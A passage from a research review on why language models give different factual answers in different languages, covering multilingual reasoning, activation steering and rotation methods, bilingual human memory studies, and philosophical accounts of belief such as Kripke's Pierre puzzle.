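| Direct answer | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Through English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Through a language the model chooses | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| 13 attempts in the question's language | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| One attempt in each of a fixed set of languages | 54.0 | 72.3 |
| 13 attempts, with the model choosing each time | 59.3 | 75.0 |

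Exploration improved ECLeKTic scores for all six models tested, among them GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Accuracy rose even for questions asked in English, from 44.5% to 56.2% when the model chose the language, so English is evidently not the best language for retrieving every fact these models store.

Telling the model the fact's true source language worked slightly less well (51.0%) than letting it choose the language (53.1%). Diskind and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from reasoning about the fact's origin, but the difference is small for a test with 384 distinct questions and could be due to chance.

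Switching languages within a single answer did not help, because in 99% of cases the model kept the answer it had given in the first language. Separate attempts avoid this but require far more computation. The CLIKE test had about 18,000 questions and needed roughly 234,000 attempts. A version in which the model predicts a few promising languages needs fewer attempts and scored 54.8% on ECLeKTic and 70.6% on CLIKE, close to the results for the full set of languages. A single attempt in a language of the model's choice takes about as much computation as ordinary reasoning and provides most of the improvement.

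### Extra attempts and extra agreement

On CLIKE, repeating the question in its own language didn't help, so the gain from other languages can't come from the number of attempts. On ECLeKTic's local facts, however, thirteen attempts in the question's language raised accuracy by 12.2 points over a direct answer, more than half of the 20.9-point gain from the best exploration method. With a similar number of attempts, using a fixed set of languages raised accuracy only 3.4 points more than repetition did, and letting the model choose the languages raised it 8.7 points more.

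With the fixed set, agreement between languages on CLIKE rose 6 points more than greater accuracy would explain, but some of this may be because combining many attempts evens out random differences. In single attempts, which avoid this problem, agreement was 58.5% when the model reasoned in the language of the question and 70.8% when it chose which language to reason in. Greater accuracy alone would have raised agreement to 67.8%, which leaves about 3 points of the increase unexplained.

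Those 3 points have a fairly mundane explanation. If a model translates a Hebrew question and its French version into Spanish, it answers nearly the same Spanish question twice, so it tends to make the same mistake both times.

### Steering English answers towards other languages

Most attempts at steering pull other languages towards English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (July 2026) instead tries to make a model questioned in English answer as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, so any success can't come from pushing every answer towards English.

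The study first measured how much the answers of Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick differed between languages. Each model answered every question in six languages, ten times at each of two temperatures. The average Jensen-Shannon distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Some of this distance is sampling noise, which the study does not quantify.

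The rest of the work used only Gemma and compared four interventions. Two fine-tuned the model with DPO, each on a different set of preferred answers. The other two left the weights unchanged. One was a persona prompt that told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born and living in Germany, Spain or Bulgaria, and the other was Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA).

Suppose the model usually gives the chess player Boris Spassky's citizenship as Russian in English but French in Spanish. The researcher runs an English multiple-choice question about Spassky through the model twice, once followed by each answer, and records the answer token's representation at one layer. Subtracting the representation for "Russia" from the one for "France" gives a direction that leads from the English preference to the Spanish one. Averaging over many such pairs gives the steering vector:

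v = average of (representation with the target-language answer − representation with the English answer)

When the model answers new questions, the researcher adds a multiple of v at the same layer for every token the model generates. The study tested 48 layers and 15 strengths, and used separate questions to choose the best combination for each language.

The table shows the distance between the answers to English questions and the answers the model gives in the other language, for the pairing rule that worked most reliably:

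| Target language | No intervention | Persona prompt | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 |
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 |

The changes for German and Bulgarian were statistically significant, though the tests had only about 25 subjects per language. At least three quarters of the distance remained in every case. The best layers for CAA were between 40 and 47, near the end of the network and around where Wang and colleagues place the language transition. The vector may therefore have more effect on which of two available answers the model gives than on whether the model can find them.

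CAA also affected results on facts that didn't need correcting. At one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the results for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36. The average loss was only about 2 percentage points of probability, but the persona prompt caused almost no such damage.

On 50 questions per country about everyday life, such as what time people eat dinner in Spain, the persona prompt raised the share of local answers from 33% to 86%, while steering with CAA left it at 33%. The prompt's gain is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt names the country, which the original question doesn't.

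The study concludes that inconsistency arises at least partly from how the model selects among answers it already has. That seems right for facts with several defensible answers, which the study deliberately included, such as the citizenship of Spassky, who was a citizen of both Russia and France. But the study measures agreement with the answer in the other language, not correctness, so it can't show how often steering recovers a missing correct answer.

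### Mapping other languages onto English

Wang and colleagues' shortcut and Lu and colleagues' steering vectors raised accuracy by changing representations in the later layers or earlier ones. Newer methods are meant to map a whole language onto English. In *Latent-space intervention for cross-lingual factual consistency*, published in August 2026, Ghorbanpour, Fierro and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer. An autoencoder is a small network that converts a representation into a different code and then rebuilds the representation from that code. The training aligns the codes for different languages.

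The reported gains on KLAR are small, at 0.44 points in accuracy and 1.02 points in agreement with English. *Fair Fact-Checking* quotes these figures and reports gains of 5.63 and 5.48 points for its own method, RoSh. It uses the same data and scoring code on three models with about 8 billion parameters.

RoSh shifts and rotates the representation h of a question in another language:

new h = (h − average for that language) × R + average for English

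R is the rotation that best matches the model's representations of 750 claims to those of their English versions. The method applies R at up to three layers, only at the token where the model gives its answer. A rotation can't stretch a representation or discard any part of it. R is also the same for every claim in a language, so it can't bring over the English answer to a new claim, as copying a representation from an English run could.

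In the main test, eight models classified claims as true or false. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama in Arabic, RoSh raised the score from 0.523 to 0.841. On average, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 0.046 to 0.011. Judging by a probe of the models' representations, 0.026 of the original gap came from weaker information about the claims outside English, and 0.021 came from the models failing to use information they had.

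The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary change of similar size would have worked. A random rotation lowered the average score from 0.820 to 0.658, and a rotation fitted to mismatched translations lowered it to 0.621. RoSh also does more than reproduce the English verdicts, since Mistral 7B's score in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, above its 0.834 in English.

The average improvement appears somewhat overstated, however. The published figure for DeepSeek-67B matches its scores in the individual languages only if Arabic, whose score barely rose (from 0.642 to 0.658), is left out. With Arabic included, RoSh closed about 22% of that model's gap rather than 80%. Judging a claim is also easier than producing the answer, so the KLAR results are more relevant to recall.

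Mapping a language onto English can also reduce accuracy and consistency. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested INCLINE, which fits a matrix for each layer without requiring it to be a rotation. On BMLAMA, INCLINE lowered accuracy and RankC in all three models, and Aya lost about 16 points on both. A version of RoSh without the rotation requirement also scored below the unmodified models. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing, because the intervention may have damaged the representation.

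### From a recovered answer to a stored fact

Some recovered answers appeared in the question itself. The Japanese question about the Preconsa district, for example, asks which company built it, and the answer is Preconsa. Once the model had the name right in Spanish, it could have answered without recalling anything about the district.

A translation can even give away the answer. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making models forget facts, found that a question about a man's greatest fear had become, in Chinese, a question about his "biggest fear of death", when the answer was death. A model that translates a question before answering it is less likely to make this mistake than software preparing a set of questions and answers, but it could still expose a clue in a name.

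Clues in names probably don't explain most of the gains. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original name during reasoning, accuracy across scripts rose by only about 2 points. Stiglitz's name is also spelled the same in Italian, English and Spanish. Still, asking in Spanish may make a model more inclined to guess La Plata. Researchers could exclude questions whose answer overlaps with a name, then ask the rest repeatedly to see whether the model consistently answers correctly in one language but not in others.

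Even a genuine recovery doesn't show that languages share one store of facts. A model could have learned about Stiglitz's degree only from Spanish text and stored the fact where it can be retrieved only in Spanish. It would still answer a question in another language correctly if it could translate the question into Spanish and the answer back.

Steering leaves the question in its original language, but it has a similar weakness. After RoSh rotates the representation of an Arabic claim into the position of an English one, the remaining layers may process it as English and draw on a separate English memory. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that a single rotation can map representations between models each trained on only one language. Those models share no weights, so a rotation can fit well without a common store of facts.

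### Answers that stay missing

Diskind and colleagues also counted how often at least one attempt gave the right answer, even if the selection step didn't pick it. The highest figures were 81.7% on ECLeKTic and 86.3% on CLIKE. No attempt gave the right answer to the other 18% and 14% of questions, or about 30% of the answers originally missing on each benchmark.

In practice, many more answers stay missing, because the model has to settle on one. Even with the best method, the model still gave about two thirds as many wrong answers on ECLeKTic as it did with direct questions, and a little over half as many on CLIKE.

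The 30% figure probably understates how much the models can't recall because, as the researchers acknowledge, many attempts can produce a right answer by luck. A model guessing at random among four plausible answers has a 98% chance of getting the right one at least once in 13 tries. Thirteen attempts in the question's own language produced the right answer at least once for 71.6% of ECLeKTic questions and 76.1% of CLIKE questions, so using other languages added only about 10 points on each.

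If every attempt to recover an answer failed, the model may never have learned the fact in any language. To separate those cases from failures of recall, researchers would have to run the same search on a model whose training text they know.

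## How memory depends on language in bilingual people

Bilingual people can generally learn a fact in one language and express it in another, but psychologists have found that language still affects their memory. It changes how quickly they recall a fact and which of several memories comes to mind first, and it sometimes affects whether they get the answer right. Papers on language models sometimes contrast the models with bilingual people. According to *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), for example, language models depend more than people do on the language of the input.

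### The setting of a memory

In 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson introduced the principle of encoding specificity, which is that people remember something more easily in a setting that resembles the one where they learned it. They store details of the setting along with the memory, and encountering those details again helps them recall it. In one experiment, scuba divers who had learned lists of words underwater remembered them better underwater than on land. *Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism* (Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, 2025) describes similar effects of mood and drunkenness, and treats language as another part of the setting.

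Someone who speaks Russian better than English may recall everything more easily in Russian, for reasons unrelated to encoding specificity. To show a match effect, researchers also need to find that people recall what they learned in English better in English. Tests of language models need the same check. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite passed it on Korean culture, where it performed better in Korean than in English, although English is probably its stronger language overall.

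### Memories of one's own life

Marian and Neisser (2000), in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, report two experiments in which they interviewed people who spoke both Russian and English. Marian (1999), in *Language-Dependent Memory*, gives detailed figures for what appear to be the same experiments. The first involved 20 students at Cornell University who had moved to the United States at an average age of 14. They heard eight words, such as "summer" and "doctor", in a Russian interview and eight in an English one, and described the first event from their lives that each word brought to mind. To hide the purpose of the experiment, Marian told them it was about storytelling. Afterwards the students said which language they had been speaking or hearing during each event.

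The second experiment, with 24 students, separated the language of the interview from the language of the words. In each interview, the experimenter said half of the words in the other language.

| Average number of events recalled | Interview in Russian | Interview in English |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, Russian-speaking times | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| First experiment, English-speaking times | 1.30 | 3.35 |
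| Second experiment, Russian-speaking times | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Second experiment, English-speaking times | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The words had a separate, apparently smaller effect. Students recalled 5.6 events from Russian-speaking times after Russian words and 4.7 after English ones.

These figures show which memories came to mind first, not which ones the students could recall. Some of the events they described in English had happened in Russian, so they could recall memories from one language while speaking the other.

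Fernandez-Duque and colleagues list replications with speakers of Polish and Danish, Japanese and English, and other pairs. Marian co-wrote the review, so it isn't an independent assessment of the idea. She also mentions an exception, a study of elderly Spanish–English bilinguals in which prompts in Spanish did not elicit memories of earlier events than prompts in English did. The participants had used both languages for almost 40 years since immigrating, so she suggests that their age at the time of an event was a poor guide to the language in which they had experienced it.

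Some memories may be more tied to language than others. *Internal languages of retrieval* (2000) distinguishes memories that come to people in words from those that come as images or ideas. It concludes that bilingual people store and retrieve certain memories in one language or the other, depending on the setting in which the memories were formed, and that this remains stable over time.

### School material and general knowledge

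An experiment by Marian and Fausey (2006) is closer to tests of factual knowledge in language models than studies of memory for life events are. As Fernandez-Duque and colleagues describe it, people who spoke English and Spanish learned material on biology, chemistry, history and mythology in one of the two languages, and then answered questions about it. They gave more correct answers when they were tested in the language they had learned the material in, but only if they were about equally good at both languages.

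Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that for people with one weaker language, the extra effort of using it hides the benefit of being tested in the language they learned in. When the second language is weak enough, being tested in it hurts performance more than the match helps. A later experiment with Turkish students who were highly proficient in English found the match effect again, this time for fictional stories. In mathematics, students who learn in one language and take a test in another solve problems more slowly and less accurately.

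The effect also depends on how many correct answers a question has. In a 2007 experiment from Marian's group, 20 people who had learned Mandarin first and English later answered general-knowledge questions in both languages. Some questions had two acceptable answers, one probably learned in Mandarin and the other probably learned in English. For example, participants asked to name a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance could name a statue of Mao or the Statue of Liberty. When asked where and when Japan launched its initial attack in the Second World War, they could answer the Marco Polo Bridge near Beijing in 1937 or Pearl Harbor in 1941.

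On these questions, participants gave the answer associated with Mandarin 72% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 49% of the time when asked in English. On questions with only one right answer, such as the capital of Illinois, the language made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants seemed to recall facts learned in Mandarin faster when asked in Mandarin, taking an average of 3.7 seconds compared with 5.6 seconds in English, but this difference was significant under only one of two statistical tests.

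Language and culture are hard to separate here, because nearly all the answers learned in Mandarin were also about China. A question in Mandarin may simply have made people think of China.

### Exact numbers and other facts

In *Language and number*, Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) avoided this problem by teaching people new material. Each of their three experiments had eight participants, all native Russian speakers who had started learning English in their teens.

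In the first experiment, participants practised exact sums, such as 54 plus 48, and estimates, such as the cube root of 29. They practised different problems in each language, then answered all of them in both. They were faster at exact sums in the language of practice. This was true even of sums practised in English, although they preferred to do arithmetic in Russian. The language made no difference for estimates. The second experiment gave the same result when participants had to find either the exact or the approximate answer to the same additions.

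The third experiment is the most relevant to factual knowledge. Participants studied an invented history lesson in one language and an invented geography lesson in the other, each 18 times over three sessions. One lesson was about farmers in a country called Kapnopa who met in a secret cave almost 430 years ago. Participants then answered two-choice questions in both languages, such as when the farmers met (430 or 480 years ago) or where they met (in a cave or in a house).

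Participants recalled large numbers faster in the language of the lesson, but recalled facts about objects equally fast in both languages. With only eight participants, the study could have missed a small effect for objects, but the difference between the two kinds of fact was statistically significant. Participants were also faster in the language of the lesson on questions about directions, times of day and seasons, so the advantage was not limited to numbers.

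Accuracy was high in both languages. The questions were about an invented country, so participants couldn't have worked out the answers and must have transferred the facts from one language to the other. Spelke and Tsivkin give two possible explanations. Participants may have recalled each fact in the language of the lesson and translated it, or they may have stored it both in that language and in a form independent of language, with the version in the language of the lesson being quicker to use for numbers. Similar explanations are possible when a language model answers correctly in a second language.

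Spelke had noticed the effect in her own memory. She could easily give American friends her summer address in France, but not her telephone number there. To give them the number, she had to say it in French, picture the digits and then read them off in English.

Dates may therefore be unusually hard for both people and models to carry between languages. Llama 8B transferred the invented people's birth and death years less often than their cities, though the cities were easier to guess. The resemblance between people and models may also be superficial, because Spelke and Tsivkin wrote all their numbers as words, which differ between Russian and English, while a model usually receives a year such as 1992 in digits that many languages share.

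### Shared concepts and separate words

The best-known model of bilingual memory is the revised hierarchical model, which Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart published in 1994. *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* describes the model as having a store of words for each language and one store of concepts that both languages use. Beginners have only weak links between the words of their second language and the concepts. An English speaker starting Spanish would understand "perro" by first thinking of "dog". With practice, the direct link from "perro" to the concept grows stronger, and the speaker relies less on the English word.

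Kroll and Stewart based the model partly on a difference between the two directions of translation. When fluent bilinguals translated words from their first language into their second, they were slower if the words all belonged to one category, such as fruit, presumably because related concepts interfered with each other. The category made no difference when they translated into their first language, which suggested that they were going straight from word to word.

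Later researchers questioned this. *Revisiting the Revised Hierarchical Model* (2018) argues that people use concepts when translating in either direction. On this account, when words share a category, it is easier to get from a second-language word to its concept but harder to get from the concept to a first-language word, and the two effects cancel out. However, *Mental representation of words and concepts in late multilingualism* largely confirmed the original model's predictions for Germans with advanced English.

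Two other changes concern the stores themselves. *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* describes the "sense model", in which a word and its translation share only part of their meaning. *Second Language Interference during First Language Processing by Arabic–English Bilinguals* discusses a rival theory called BIA+, in which both languages are generally active whichever one a person is using. For example, Spanish speakers looking for a clock in a picture also tend to look at a nail, because the Spanish word for nail, "clavo", starts like "clock".

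The 1994 model resembles Wang and colleagues' account of LLaMA2, in which languages share concepts in the middle layers and separate only when the model produces words. The detour through the first language also looks like LLaMA2's bias towards English. But the psychological models describe how people understand and translate words. Even if "dog" and "perro" lead to the same concept, a fact about a particular dog may be easier to recall in one language than in the other. The Cornell students presumably had much the same everyday concepts in Russian and English, yet they recalled more events from Russian-speaking times when given Russian words than when given English ones.

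### How far the comparison goes

People and models are most alike when a question has several acceptable answers. The Mandarin speakers tended to name Mao or the Statue of Liberty depending on the language, and models named Alexander Popov as a pioneer of radio far more often in Russian than in other languages. In both cases, the language helps to select one of several answers the person or model could have given, so neither result is a failure of memory.

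When bilingual people recall a fact with a single answer in a language other than the one they learned it in, they are mostly just slower. A model that answers immediately can't take extra time to retrieve a weak memory, because it runs through the same number of layers for every token. The closest equivalent of Spelke's detour through French is to let the model reason in any language before it answers, which recovered many missing answers in Diskind and colleagues' tests. A fair comparison with people should therefore use models that can reason first.

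People and models differ most on newly taught facts. Spelke and Tsivkin's participants could use a fact in their other language after going through a lesson 18 times, whereas Gaber and colleagues' models showed almost no transfer after 1,000 exposures. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the participants already knew both languages well and the models were being trained on theirs from scratch. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* started from a model already trained on English, but it was still being trained on Persian and also transferred little. A fine-tuned model such as Llama 8B is a closer match for the participants, and it transferred a substantial share of the invented facts, though less than half in any language.

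People may also have ways of remembering that don't depend on words. Someone who reads about farmers meeting in a cave can picture the cave and later describe the picture in either language. This might explain why participants so easily recalled facts about objects in the language they hadn't learned them in, although Spelke and Tsivkin didn't test it. A model trained only on text can connect the two languages only through what it has learned from words.

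Another difference is that a person can notice when two answers conflict. Marian describes a woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade. When someone asked for her apartment number in her native language, she gave the number of her old flat in her home country, then quickly corrected herself. A model that answers the same question in two separate conversations cannot compare its answers. But people don't always notice conflicts either, as in the philosopher Saul Kripke's story of Pierre, who doesn't realize that "Londres" and "London" are the same city.

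*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) compared Dutch–English models with human readers on words spelled the same in both languages. Some of these words, such as "water", have the same meaning in both. Others are false friends, such as "room", which means "cream" in Dutch. The models generally kept the two languages separate. One language affected the other only when both used the same embedding for a word, and the effects resembled those in human readers under only some of these conditions.

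None of these experiments gave people and models the same new facts. Researchers could teach both a set of invented dates and places in one language, then ask about them in the other. The model would need to already know both languages well, and the names should be unfamiliar to both the people and the model. Half of the questions could have a strict time limit for people and require an immediate answer from the model. If people did as badly as the model under the time limit but much better without it, their advantage would come mainly from being able to translate in their heads. If they did well even when rushed, they would probably have stored the facts in a form they could recall in either language.

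## Whether divergent answers show one belief or several

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) describes Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard that Londres is beautiful and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours rather than by translating from French. He says in English that London is not pretty, but he doesn't take back what he said in French, because he doesn't realize that both names refer to the same city.

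Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. People normally answer such questions by relying on two principles:

- Disquotation: if a normal speaker of a language sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, the speaker believes what the sentence states.
- Translation: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is true there.

The principles of disquotation and translation together imply that Pierre believes London is pretty, given what he says in French. Disquotation alone implies that he believes London is not pretty, given what he says in English.

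Kripke finds a problem with every account of what Pierre believes. Pierre hasn't given up the belief he expresses in French, since he still repeats it. He also seems to have the belief he expresses in English, because he talks just like his neighbours. If an electric shock erased all his French, he would be like them, and the shock could hardly have given him a new belief. Saying he has neither belief raises both problems. But if he has both, he contradicts himself, and even a brilliant logician in his position couldn't discover the contradiction by logic alone.

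A stronger form of disquotation adds that a speaker who isn't holding back will assent to whatever he believes. Pierre doesn't assent to "London is pretty", so he both believes and doesn't believe that London is pretty. In *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, Sider presents this version as four plausible statements that can't all be true.

Kripke leaves the puzzle unsolved. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that nobody is justified in attributing either belief to Pierre. In a 1994 paper listed in The Logic Museum's bibliography of replies, Graeme Forbes argues that the puzzle is only about how other people report a confused person's beliefs.

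### How a model differs from Pierre

LLaMA2 named Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Chinese. Unlike Pierre, who doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, a model that can translate "Canada" should be able to tell that both questions concern the same country, so ignorance of that kind probably doesn't explain LLaMA2's answers. It is a better explanation for errors with obscure names, as when a model turns the Spanish company Preconsa into "Prikon" and no longer identifies the company in question.

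Kripke's principles also apply less easily to a model. Disquotation requires sincere assent on reflection, and a model may change its answer when it reasons first or when someone repeats the question. Kripke excludes sentences whose meaning depends on who is speaking. A question about "the emergency number" may refer to different countries' numbers in Korean and in English, so different answers needn't conflict.

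### Four ways to describe the model

LLaMA2 may have a single belief and fail to express it in Chinese. Someone who means to say "Ottawa" but accidentally says "Toronto" still believes that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. This explanation is strongest when the model's internal representations contain the right answer and a small correction to them makes the model give it.

Another interpretation is that the model has several beliefs, each active in its own setting. Philosophers call this fragmentation. In 1982 David Lewis described how he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different parts of this inconsistent set on different occasions. Andy Egan has argued that fragmentation can be an advantage when some of the ways a person forms beliefs are unreliable,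 since a mistake in one part needn't affect the others.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a fragmented mind as a table of the information a person can use for each purpose. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt" but immediately recognize that "dreamt" is one. A language model's table could have a row for each language, with the year 1992 available for questions about Kreeda Bharti in Hindi but nothing available in Hebrew.

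Eric Schwitzgebel's work suggests a third description, since he treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to say, do, feel and infer certain things. A person who is slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname has some of these tendencies and lacks others, so neither "knows it" nor "doesn't know it" quite fits. A model that gives the right year in six Hebrew answers out of ten might be in a similar in-between state. On this view, there is no further fact to discover once researchers have described what the model tends to do.

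Finally, the model may have no belief about the matter and only reproduce what speakers of each language tend to write. One argument for this is that language models are built only to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people still came to track the truth about many things. A better argument is that some answers change when the model takes on a different role, as GPT-4's answers about disputed territories did.

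### Standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in a model's internal representations, because its behaviour is a limited guide. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning leaves it the same.
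- Uniformity: it marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work for cities, numbers and people. If the model marked true statements about cities in one direction and true statements about numbers in the opposite direction, researchers would need two methods, and the representation would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this standard because a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the right answers. A model could also track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in a sense, but no single representation of them.

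They define uniformity over subjects and don't discuss languages, but the definition extends naturally to them. Uniformity across languages is easy to confuse with coherence. A model could mark truth in the same way in English and Chinese, yet mark "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as true in one language and false in the other. Such a model would be uniform but incoherent, since a translation is a kind of rewording, and this would be the clearest evidence of two conflicting beliefs.

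Meeting the accuracy standard is, on its own, weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Settled facts are also facts that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online, so the probe may pick up one of these properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had done well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. With several languages, a probe may also pick up what speakers of each language generally accept.

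### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a way to measure whether a model knows more than it expresses. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer or labels it "True". An internal score can use the model's internal representations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

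When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers paired each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the right answer first in 3 of the 8 pairs, so K, the share of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. Ranking them by the model's own true-or-false judgement ordered 5 pairs correctly, and a probe ordered all 8 correctly.

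The full study covered about 1,700 English questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

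A perfect K is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds, because K measures only the order of the answers. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo" an 8% chance of being correct and "BMW Group" 6.5%. The question also contained the name "Volvo", so the probe could have ranked the answers well even if the model had no memory of the bus. Across all the questions, the probe's top choice was right 32% of the time when the candidates always included the right answer, compared with 21% for the model's ordinary answers. Apparently, the model either lacked most of these facts or held them in a form the probe could not detect.

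Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare languages, but their definition of K suggests how to do so. It averages over all wordings of a question, although they tested only one. If translations counted as wordings, a model with a K of 1 in Hindi and 0.4 in Hebrew would score 0.7, which would hide the difference. Reporting K separately for each language would avoid this. A high internal K and a low external K in Hebrew would suggest that the model holds the belief but fails to express it in that language. If both were low, the model would seem to lack the belief in Hebrew.

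### Whether a marker of truth works in another language

*Fair Fact-Checking*, the study that rotated other languages' representations towards English, provides the closest test of this kind. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's verdicts on Arabic claims were close to chance, but a probe of its representations of the same claims had an AUROC of 0.871, slightly above that of the model's verdicts in English (0.857). Across eight models, the average AUROC outside English was 0.910 for the probes and 0.823 for the models' verdicts.

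The researchers apparently fitted a separate probe for each language, so these scores show that the Arabic representations contain the information, but not that the model represents truth in Arabic as it does in English. The rotation result is better evidence on that point. The researchers illustrate it with a toy model whose output depends only on a representation's first coordinate. True and false claims differ in the first coordinate in English but in the second in Arabic, so the model's output doesn't distinguish true Arabic claims from false ones. Rotating the Arabic representations by 90 degrees fixes this by moving the difference to the first coordinate. The improvement in real models suggests that they represent truth similarly in many languages, but along different directions.

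It is harder to train a probe in one language and use it unchanged in another. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained detectors of false answers on English and tested them in languages including Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. These detectors did significantly worse than ones trained in the language being tested. A detector trained on all five languages together closed most of the gap, but it may have learned a separate cue for each language. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models in English and Arabic and found that detection carried over between the two languages in some of them, including Phi4-mini and Ministral.

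Xiao and colleagues found that their probes for false premises transferred between languages better at some layers than at others. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. In the last layers of the models they tested, the representations of different languages diverged again. The researchers also found a direction that separated true statements from false ones in eight languages, including Thai and Indonesian, but they had fitted it to all eight at once.

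A probe's failure in another language should also be compared with its failures in English. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect on them from layer 4, but up to layer 10 it got negated statements backwards, classifying true ones as false. It handled both kinds in the middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some of a model's markers of truth work for every subject and others for only one. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) calls transfer between datasets challenging.

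Whether these results show uniformity depends on how strictly one applies the standard. Using a separate rotation for each language counts against uniformity, because each rotation is a different way of reading the representation. But Herrmann and Levinstein allow more complex methods if researchers can predict where to look, and one rotation works for new claims in the same language. More seriously, these studies mostly report averages. To decide between one belief and two, researchers would need to read the marker for the facts on which a model's answers diverge.

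### Four tests

The four descriptions lead to different predictions about LLaMA2 and Canada's capital:

| | Can the model produce "Ottawa" in Chinese? | Which city do its Chinese inferences fit? | What happens when it sees both answers? | What does the truth marker favour in Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, badly expressed | Usually | Ottawa | It keeps Ottawa | Ottawa |
| Several beliefs | Rarely | Toronto | It has to give one up | Toronto |
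| In-between state | Sometimes | Ottawa on some questions, Toronto on others | It wavers | Neither clearly |
| Only reports | If the prompt describes a speaker who would give it | Whichever the speaker would accept | Its choice depends on the speaker | What speakers accept |

Researchers should try to recover the answer entirely in Chinese, because an answer the model finds by reasoning in English shows only what it can do in English. They should also offer the answer as an option, since *Inside-Out* shows that a model may rank an answer highly yet fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. *SWORD* already has suitable material, with 500 facts, each written as one true and four false statements in eight languages.

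To test inference, researchers could ask in Chinese whether Canada's capital is on Lake Ontario, which is true of Toronto but not Ottawa. Kripke's story suggests a harder test. Suppose Pierre had said in French that if New York is pretty, London is too, and now says in English that London is not pretty. He can't conclude that New York isn't pretty, because he can't connect the two statements. A fragmented model should similarly fail questions that combine a fact it can recall only in Hindi with one it can recall only in Hebrew, even if it answers correctly when asked about each one in the right language.

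When researchers show a model both answers, it may give up its own just to agree with the user. To control for this, they would need to challenge right and wrong answers equally often. They would also need to put both candidates in the same language, because models tend to follow a source written in the language of the question. A preference for the right answer would then be harder to explain by deference or language. Even so, the correction would usually last only for that conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model keeps no memory between conversations, so it would give the old answers again the next day, whereas Pierre would presumably remember that Londres is London.

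The marker test should include a check that the model uses the marker, because a probe may detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. Researchers can change the representation from "true" to "false" and see whether the model's verdict and inferences change too.

### A settled, an obscure and a disputed fact

The evidence favours the view that LLaMA2 had one belief about Canada's capital but expressed it badly. "Ottawa" ranked highly in its middle layers, although a high ranking doesn't show that the model judged it to be the right answer. The small Llama's Arabic result does show such a judgement, but for other widely documented facts. There is less divergence to explain in larger models, since Qwen 32B judged the same claims almost as well in other languages as in English.

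The tests can't distinguish one belief from two matching ones, because the marker would favour "Ottawa" in both languages either way. The editing experiments suggest that separate copies are common. Whether two matching copies count as one belief or two makes little practical difference until someone changes one of them.

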